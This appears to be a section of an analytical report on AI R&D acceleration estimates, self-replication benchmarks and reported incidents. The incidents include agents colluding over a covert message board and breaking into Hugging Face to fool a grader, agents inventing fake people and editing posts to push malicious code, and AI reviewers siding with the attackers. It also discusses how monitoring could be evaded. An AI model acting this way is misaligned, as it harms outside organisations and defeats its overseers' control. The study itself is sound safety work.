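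METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers tasks with a clear right answer or a test that a computer can run. METR called its uncertainty high and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year.

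This supports about half of premise 1, because AI is speeding up research at a leading developer but hasn't taken it over. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

### The index behind the estimate

The public case for a factor of two depends mostly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model a capability, choosing the values that best predict the actual scores, so researchers can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) reads the recent trend as about 29 points a year, which implies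 about 15 points a year before October 2025.

The confidence interval covers only chance variation under one method of analysis. When METR tried other reasonable methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to attribute to AI.

Including models from all developers gives 1.4 instead of 1.9. METR suggested two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with other developers misleading. The public data don't settle which explanation is right.

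The benchmarks are also becoming less useful, because a test can't measure further improvement once models answer nearly every question correctly. The index then has to rely on the few tests that remain hard. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find the same problem with public models, whose abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

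Some of the rise might be a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview, part of a new family of larger Anthropic models, scored far above the earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, written before METR's assessment, suggests that unusually large training compute could explain the jump, in which case progress might slow again afterwards. This explanation could fit the public models alone, but Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it can't fit the later unreleased models, because their scores kept climbing quickly.

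But a jump and a faster pace could both be real. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, the later scores still rose 1.63 times as fast as the earlier ones. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times its old speed for much of 2026 and only recently reached double the old speed. That would make the past year less remarkable, but it would also make the next year more worrying because the pace would still be rising.

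### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of research, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

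The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Readers can inspect the index scores and argue about trend lines, as dprkay did, but they can't examine most of METR's reasons for the 80% attributed to AI or for its view on bottlenecks, because those are redacted. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it, so it can't be a simple proof of METR's conclusions.

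METR took no payment from Anthropic and kept control of its conclusions, but it depends on companies for future access. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. These are reasons for some caution, but they don't suggest a particular direction of error. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and faster progress appeals to investors but also invites regulation.

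It is probably sensible to give METR's judgement real weight while keeping a wider range than its central estimate suggests. An outsider who ignored the redacted evidence would estimate an acceleration between 1.1 and 2.9 and have very little idea how much of it AI had caused.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had already committed to watching for this kind of acceleration. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026, progress counts as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast overall as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is plausibly the reason (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

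Anthropic's public risk report of August said the speed-up from AI was significant but less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public report's "less than two" was therefore accurate but not very informative.

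METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

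Whether progress has reached the doubling in Anthropic's policy depends somewhat on the wording. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered, which could be higher than the average for those months. And if AI accounts for only 80% of a doubling, AI alone hasn't doubled the rate of progress. Whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1 matters little to the argument about loss of control. It matters more that a company can be this close to its own threshold for months while outsiders have only a one-line public statement to argue from.

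### Why 1.7 times faster progress is a large claim

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's figures to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since $2^{0.8}$ is roughly 1.74.

A company whose staff became 1.7 times as productive would not progress 1.7 times as fast. AI improves partly because developers train on more compute, and that part doesn't speed up when researchers do. Better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. Researchers are also only one input to better algorithms, alongside compute for experiments. Let *p* be the factor by which overall progress speeds up, *s* the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms, *a* the speed-up in algorithmic progress and *L* the speed-up in research labour. If labour and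 experiment compute matter equally, then

$$a=1+\frac{p-1}{s},\qquad L=a^{2}$$

The square appears because doubling labour alone multiplies research output by only about 1.4. With *s* at one half, the results are as follows.

| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
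| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

So making staff 1.7 times as productive raises the pace of progress by about 15%. For progress to be 1.7 times as fast, staff would need to be nearly six times as productive. Before METR's assessment, informed outsiders' estimates were close to the top of this table. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cited a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI made research labour 1.7 times as productive. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

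Cotra reasons similarly from METR's factor of two, which would require algorithmic progress to be two to three times as fast and labour to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra then raises the productivity figure to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner and each new one takes more work. A tenfold speed-up here means that researchers do everything, from typing to meetings, ten times faster. This differs from having ten times as many staff, who would get in each other's way.

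Direct evidence on productivity is inconsistent and hard to interpret. A METR experiment found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In Anthropic's April 2026 survey, staff reported an average of 4 times, and informal staff reports now put the figure at about 12 times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contribute eight times as many lines of code per day as before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

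The surveys deserve the least weight. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier one in May and found that the results provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a true fourfold speed-up as very unlikely at the time. The match between the calculated 10 and the reported 12, which Cotra finds striking, is mild support at best, because METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 would allow anything from 2.6 to 25.

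If METR's attribution is roughly right, though, it is evidence against the most severe version of the compute bottleneck. In that version of the growth model, extra labour could at most double research output, so no number of AI researchers could make algorithmic progress 2.4 times as fast. Either chips limit research less than that, or AI has also helped developers choose better experiments or run them with less compute. Either possibility would make it easier for a developer to start an intelligence explosion.

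### Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027

The AI Futures Project's forecasters had not expected this. Even their most aggressive model-based forecast, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would make progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. The reported speedup is also about five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. In August, the same team had estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

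In response, Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive at some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029, and was the most bullish of them. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They reached these views by comparing several methods:

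| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

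(Research taste here means skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue.)

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw largely on data from Anthropic and several depend directly on METR's estimate or the staff reports. One mistake could move most of them together. The last method also starts from a model that had given the present situation a very low probability. Keeping only its fastest runs shows what usually follows in those runs, which isn't much help if the model has the wrong structure. When Lifland and colleagues added the condition that AI's contribution was only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They looked for reasons the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

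Even so, the forecast doesn't depend on an explosion, because the straight-line method gives 2027 while assuming that research continues at its recent pace, without further acceleration from automation. A sceptic has to argue that the recent pace was overstated or won't last, or that the remaining skills are much harder than the ones AI has already gained.

Cotra extrapolates further. If the help that researchers get from AI keeps growing as AI improves, each advance makes the next one arrive sooner, and Cotra estimates that this would "naively" lead to superintelligence within a year. The estimate assumes that the acceleration compounds, which in the software growth equation means that AI's contribution grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. METR's measurement doesn't show whether the acceleration compounds, because a single doubling of speed is compatible with a ratio *r* above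 or below 1. Research could speed up once, as AI takes over the tasks it is good at, and then stay at the new speed.

Progress could even slow down again. By Cotra's own argument, AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. If AI's usefulness levelled off for a year, the doubling in speed would gradually disappear.

OpenAI's timetable is somewhat slower than these forecasts. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. A company's target isn't a neutral forecast, but OpenAI has little obvious reason to make its timetable look slow.

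### Other explanations and contrary evidence

Anthropic may only have caught up with a change that OpenAI made earlier. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best scores on the public version of the index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores did not begin to rise twice as fast until late 2025. The industry as a whole is not now moving at four times its original speed, as it should be if AI assistance had doubled the pace again.

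This is a good objection to relying on the index alone. It fits METR's view that other factors influenced the start of the acceleration, and it would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. It doesn't explain why METR, which saw the internal data, attributed most of the *current* pace to AI, but readers can't see METR's reasons. Scores over the next year could help distinguish the two accounts, because a late change of training method should give a steady new pace, while growing help from AI should make the scores rise faster still.

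Hiring is another possible explanation. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes mention hiring, and one of them calls it the biggest factor. Another researcher prefers an explanation that is redacted but evidently isn't AI.

OpenAI's data are harder to reconcile with a large speed-up from AI. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reviews the figures in OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November. Use of coding agents had grown roughly tenfold since July and lines of code per person had also risen sharply, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had almost doubled progress at Anthropic, it should have had a similar effect at OpenAI. Perhaps it did, through better-chosen experiments, which a simple count would miss. But a compute bottleneck would produce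 much the same figures.

In the same report, the agents' success varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Training a model requires all of these, so the slowest remaining part tends to limit the overall speed.

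METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far progress on these carries over to real-world work more broadly. Some of the most important decisions in research can't be checked against a known correct answer. In September, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

AI that leaves such decisions to people can still save them a lot of time, so this doesn't contradict METR. But it suggests that the forecasts for 2027 are weakest on research taste, which a superhuman AI researcher would need but no benchmark measures well.

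Revenue offers a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks, because customers pay for help with messy tasks too. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold, became a bigger part of the total. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and how many chips a company has for serving customers, so it is only weak evidence about the pace of research.

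### Whether the leader is pulling away

The evidence so far doesn't show that a lead is widening. Suppose Anthropic and a rival start level on the index, and Anthropic gains 29 points over the next year. If the rival stays at the old pace of 15 points a year, it ends the year 14 points behind, which is about eleven months of its own progress. If the rival also gains 29 points, they remain level. METR's finding about Anthropic is compatible with both outcomes, but only the first would support premise 2.

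Public comparisons of the top developers are mixed. nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's best scores on the public index are now rising faster than OpenAI's, which would widen Anthropic's lead if it continued. Grendel1209 considers OpenAI's models less usable than Anthropic's but thinks GPT-6.2 is not far behind Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's lead may be larger than this suggests, with benchmarks too saturated to show it. But recent history fits poorly with premise 2. By nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 put it ahead of everyone for a while. Anthropic then sped up by a similar factor from a slightly higher starting rate, caught up and took the lead. Someone extending OpenAI's trend two years ago would have wrongly expected OpenAI to be ahead now.

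Acceleration also turns the same lead in months into a larger gap in index points, as the growth models predict. A three-month lead is about 4 points when progress is 15 points a year and about 7 when it is 29. By itself, this would give Anthropic a somewhat bigger advantage, but nowhere near a decisive one.

Public comparisons cover released models, but premise 2 is about the systems that companies use internally. If a leader withholds its best model for two months longer than a follower does, a three-month lag between their public releases means a five-month lag between their internal models. METR could date Anthropic's unreleased models by when most employees gained access, but it had no equivalent dates for OpenAI or Google. An evaluator with the same access to two developers could compare their internal models month by month, and would learn more about premise 2 than from the public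 rankings.

Compute is even harder to compare. Companies seldom publish how many chips they control, and even less often how many they use for research, so estimates of each developer's share are largely guesswork. METR's assessment covered training compute for only one company, Anthropic. Todd's revenue figures suggest that Anthropic's ability to pay for chips was growing faster than OpenAI's until the spring of 2026, but they don't show which company had more chips.

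Coding agents use a growing amount of compute. According to dprkay's reading of OpenAI's September report, a researcher there who used agents more heavily than 90% of colleagues was using $7,500 worth a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier, though the true cost could be a tenth of that. In November, Udinmwen put the heaviest users' bills at up to $23,000 a day. Chips can't run agents and experiments at the same time, so a developer needs plenty of chips for both. A developer with slightly worse models but more spare chips could already be doing more research than its rival.

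## Experiments and incidents involving resource gathering by current AI systems

Premise 5 requires AI systems to control compute, money and machines for their own purposes. Using expensive compute at work doesn't meet this requirement, because the companies that run the agents provide it. Researchers have tested parts of the required ability on models going back to early 2023. In the summer of 2026, agents also attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Those incidents are better evidence on premises 3 and 4 than any planned test of resource gathering.

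### Earning money, buying compute and making copies

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published RepliBench, a benchmark to measure whether a model could spread on its own. Its 20 groups of tasks cover getting money and compute, copying a model's weights, setting up the copy on new machines and keeping it running there. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider.

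According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on 11 of these evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models exceeded 60%. They did best at getting money and compute, and struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines. AISI simplified the tasks and warns that a model which passes them might still fail in the real world.

RepliBench also scores each step separately. A system with an independent 60% chance of success at each of four steps would complete all four in only 13% of attempts. Scores that allow several tries can also overstate reliability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had better than even odds on 15 of the 20 groups when it got ten tries at each, but a system with a 7% chance per try would also have better than even odds over ten independent tries. That success rate might be good enough for a program guessing passwords, but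 it is less useful for an agent that has to deceive a bank, which may close the account after one failure.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) combined several of the steps. They told an agent to break into a server, copy an AI model and its required software onto the server, and start the copy. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

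| Model | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These figures exclude attempts in which the model refused. Counting refusals as failures lowers the success rate to 73% for Opus 4.6 and 15% for GPT-5.4. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a freely available model called Qwen. One small version of Qwen copied itself in 33% of attempts, using a single data-centre chip. In a separate run, after one initial instruction, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours.

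The success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, and companies now have stronger models than any of these, but the servers were easy targets. Each had one simple weakness, no further defences and enough computing power to run the model, and the researchers had arranged for the agent to find the next server automatically. For a larger version of Qwen, the success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At a 6% success rate, each copy would have to attack about 17 such servers to produce one more copy, while at 81%, attacking two would be more than enough for the number of copies to grow.

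The agents were also following instructions, so the experiment measures their ability, not whether they would act without being told to. The evidence on that question depends on whether pressure from the situation counts as a prompt. AISI had seen no evidence of spontaneous attempts when it wrote its trends report. Air and colleagues cite earlier work in which more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when they had the necessary access and were under pressure to keep a service running.

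An agent could also pay for its copies. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that earns revenue, pays for its own computation and storage, and deploys a copy on a rented machine once it has saved enough. For example, an agent that earns $1,500 a month, costs $1,000 a month to run and needs $2,000 to set up a copy could fund one every four months. If it earned only $900 a month, it would run out of money. Whether agents can spread this way therefore depends on the margin between their income and costs, which none of these replication tests measures.

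The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring how much AI agents could earn. It tests them on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so this figure is a poor guide to what current agents could earn.

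The index also leaves out most of running a business, such as finding clients, proving identity, collecting payment and covering costs. An agent that often failed would soon lose clients, though it could choose the kinds of work it did well. Competition is probably a bigger obstacle, because clients can hire the legitimate version of a model to do any job a rogue copy can do. Prices should then fall towards the cost of running the model, which would leave the rogue copy little money to save.

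Developers now worry less about models spreading on their own. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the capabilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it. This makes some sense, because an escaped copy starts with a few stolen or rented machines, while copies inside the company can already use its data centres. Agents' behaviour inside a developer's own network matters more for rapid power accumulation.

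### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on a benchmark called ExploitGym, intending each agent to work alone. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters, the "flag", as proof. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and many of the tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used in the way the test requires. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

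METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, is the main outside account of what followed. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a service meant to supply them with software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

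In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it, the trouble starts two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training and got onto the internet | One team saw both in late May, but leaders of the later security response did not know their significance |
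| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the software service | Traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted testing |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 13–19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Began investigating after an alert on 19 July |
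| 20 July | | Linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face |

OpenAI found that the agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords and keys for other parts of Hugging Face's systems, including its internal messaging. OpenAI says none of its own customers' data was affected.

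OpenAI did not stop the attack. In the early hours of 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at once. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in and about ten weeks after the first note, OpenAI's staff discovered that the attackers were the company's own agents.

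#### How well the agents worked together

Almost all the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed on parts of their assignments. When an early organiser was running out of its computing budget, it sent its notes to a newer agent with the same task. When the attack began, 533 agents were already on the message board, and over 90% of them quickly joined.

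Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. To learn how the marking program worked, agents had to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left. One agent judged that its own prospects might already be near zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." METR found little sign of agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

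Nobody had instructed the agents to form a group. OpenAI thinks the habit came from training agents to cooperate on shared tasks, and that it generalised to agents that were supposed to work alone. *AI 2027* had suggested a similar cause for the cooperation between copies of Agent-4. This makes premise 4 more plausible than the theory alone does, because companies are paying to develop agents' ability to cooperate.

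Goals also spread from agent to agent. OpenAI describes one agent that paused after recognising that its instructions did not cover running code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and carried on. If copies accept goals from one another this readily, they can act together without shared long-term aims, which is a problem for a developer who relies on some agents to monitor others.

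The group was far from unified, though. Agents ignored requests to pause, blocked one another's work and argued over false alarms. A few refused to take part. One asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and no email went out. But METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that tried. That is a very poor result for a developer counting on honest copies to report dishonest ones.

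Agents also cooperated across models. On 19 July, agents from a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. They could use these resources without sharing any long-term aim with the earlier agents. This is one way a series of short-lived agents could accumulate more than any of them set out to gain.

#### What the agents were trying to do

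METR found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn more about a marking program so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for every task, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have submitted their flags on the first day and passed. Early reports had assumed that the agents wanted to steal answers. Fortune (2026) described them as searching Hugging Face's datasets for material that would help them pass, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

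METR used AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It counted 97 that were interested in the marking program, 89 that wanted solutions or other agents' records, 66 that had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or passwords, and 21 that wanted to help their peers. METR had no time to check these labels closely.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks the incident was far more serious than the cheating known six months earlier. Compared with those cases, she wrote, it felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover that begins with control of the AI company. The figure describes how far AI behaviour has moved towards such a takeover, not the probability of one. She worries that another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to maintain a hidden operation inside their developer. They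 could then draw in later models, which could help weaken the monitoring, much as in Christiano's scenario. She expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months of August 2026.

These agents seem to have been trying to pass a test. They showed no sign of trying to govern anything, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they intended to hide from people. The agent that had handed out many assignments seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face once its helpers found no link to the tests there. When Hugging Face cut the agents off, one assumed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

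The aim of passing a test still satisfies most of premise 3. The agents were trying to fool a marking program, which OpenAI didn't intend, and they gathered passwords, servers and administrator rights because these might help. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this pattern.

The reply does identify a real gap in how long the aim lasts and how many resources it could use. An agent that wants to pass a test has no further use for a stolen server once it has passed, but a system with a lasting aim in the world would keep finding uses for more resources. The incident therefore supports premise 3 at the scale of a few days and a few dozen servers, but is much weaker evidence for it at the scale of years and data centres.

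Two features of the incident make that gap smaller than it looks. An impossible task never ends, so an agent that won't give up can keep finding reasons to acquire resources. Some agents also stopped reasoning about their own tasks and worked on whatever might be useful to the group. A company could plausibly give similar agents an open-ended goal, such as making next year's model better, for which more compute would always be useful.

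Carlsmith's comparison between seizing power and cooperating also helps explain the sacrifices. An agent that believed the marking program had already disqualified it saw almost no value in following the rules, so it had little to lose from a risky plan. OpenAI is now training models to recognise a broken task, say so and stop, which in effect gives them a worthwhile alternative to cheating.

Cotra's "more than 50%" seems reasonable for coordination, where there was a very large change from single agents editing their own tests to hundreds dividing up an attack. It seems too high for the whole path, because the agents would still have had to hide from people looking for them, survive retraining and gain power outside computer networks, and they had hardly begun to do any of these.

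The behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This is reassuring about products but less reassuring about premise 5, because research models inside a company often run without those protections, as they did here.

### Whether developers would notice and stop an attempt

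Many people's first objection to concerns about rapid power accumulation is that somebody would notice and switch the systems off. The record so far gives this some support. Nobody has lost control of an AI system for more than a few weeks, and in each known case people eventually shut the agents down.

AISI had its own incident within days of OpenAI's. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused to approve it. The agent had invented several people to press the maintainer for approval, and had edited its earlier posts to look harmless when someone challenged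 it.

AISI's security staff noticed strange network traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and stopped every run within an hour. They relied on general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the agents as they worked. The agents did not escape, since AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents from succeeding.

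In its first account, AISI could not establish how far the model had understood that its targets were real. The evidence of understanding is clearer for the agents at Hugging Face. METR found that they often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and that ethical doubts rarely stopped them.

OpenAI's case is the harder one for the objection because its staff had noticed warning signs. One team saw the messages in May, and others traced an alert to the agents in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. The failure was mostly that people didn't understand what they were seeing, or that those who did couldn't stop the test.

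Shutting everything down was also slow. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs soon after it began investigating on 19 July. It reported that all work with that family of models had ended by 23 July, then found another copy and shut it down on 29 July. This pace is reasonable for a company handling an emergency, but Agent-4 in *AI 2027* thinks about 50 times as fast as a human. At that speed, the nine days between the break-in at Hugging Face and its discovery would amount to more than a year of human thinking.

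OpenAI will probably handle a similar incident better. It has AI monitors that read what a model writes as it reasons, but it had not applied them to this test. OpenAI calculates that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It now requires such monitoring for its stronger models during training and testing whenever they can use tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

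OpenAI has also shown that it will accept setbacks to its research. In August it paused part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold, which it said caused significant costs and delays.

OpenAI's repairs have a worse record. It tightened the software service on 5 and 6 July, but agents had found a new way onto the internet by 8 July, so it would be unwise to assume that the next repair will hold. Still, pausing was a much better response than in June, when staff let the test continue. OpenAI's willingness to pause would be tested more severely if pausing let a rival overtake it, the same pressure that decides the committee's vote in *AI 2027*.

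Monitoring offers less protection if a single missed attempt is enough for a takeover. Suppose staff have a 90% chance of catching each attempt. Over ten independent attempts, they have a 65% chance of missing at least one. But the chance of missing the first three in a row is only 0.1%, and catching any of them would reveal that the agents are misaligned. Developers therefore have the advantage if a takeover needs many steps, each of which might expose it, but the agents have the advantage if a single success lets them disable the monitoring. The agents at OpenAI had administrator access to a research cluster by the time the company responded, and they were not trying to use it against the monitors.

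The investigation also raises a problem for premise 4 that has little to do with hiding. The transcripts were too long for METR to read without AI, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign of lying, but found that its AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a false description, and an analyst suggested that this might be less worrying than it seemed because the other agents had approved it. As AI systems produce more work than people can read, the premise that we would notice increasingly depends on other AI systems noticing and telling someone.

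The record is also limited to known incidents, though companies can search for others. After discovering that models in a faulty test had reached real computers, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew of and no others as bad or worse. This is useful evidence against a large number of hidden cases, provided that the transcripts were accurate. At OpenAI, about 7% of the transcripts METR studied contained false records of what an agent had done. These false records were small, obvious trials of a technique meant for the marking program, but a person reading the transcripts would have seen them too.

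### Why these results are hard to extend to stronger systems

The agents that attacked Hugging Face made little effort to hide from people. They flooded a shared service with traffic until it crashed, and wrote their plans in readable words. The agent in AISI's worst case tried harder to hide, inventing people and editing posts, but it also sent data through an anonymity network, and that traffic set off the alarm. A system able to conceal its activity would leave fewer traces, so people would see a record of crude and noisy attempts even if quieter ones were possible. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence about monitoring than about cooperation, which the agents had no reason to fake.

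Impossible tasks were a major cause of the attack on Hugging Face, and in some runs AISI's agents had misleading instructions. More capable systems might behave better simply because they get stuck less often. But developers will give them harder tasks, and AISI saw the same conduct in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the problem properly.

Now that developers know about these behaviours, they train against them, so the next models will probably show fewer of them in tests. A lower attack rate alone wouldn't show whether the models' aims had improved or they had only become better at recognising situations where attacks get punished.

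Finding out whether an AI system would take over would require giving it a real opportunity to do so, with no hint that anyone was checking. Researchers cannot safely run that experiment on a system strong enough for the answer to matter. They can only offer smaller opportunities, which a system that cares about the long term might reasonably turn down.

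## Historical and military evidence on turning a lead into control

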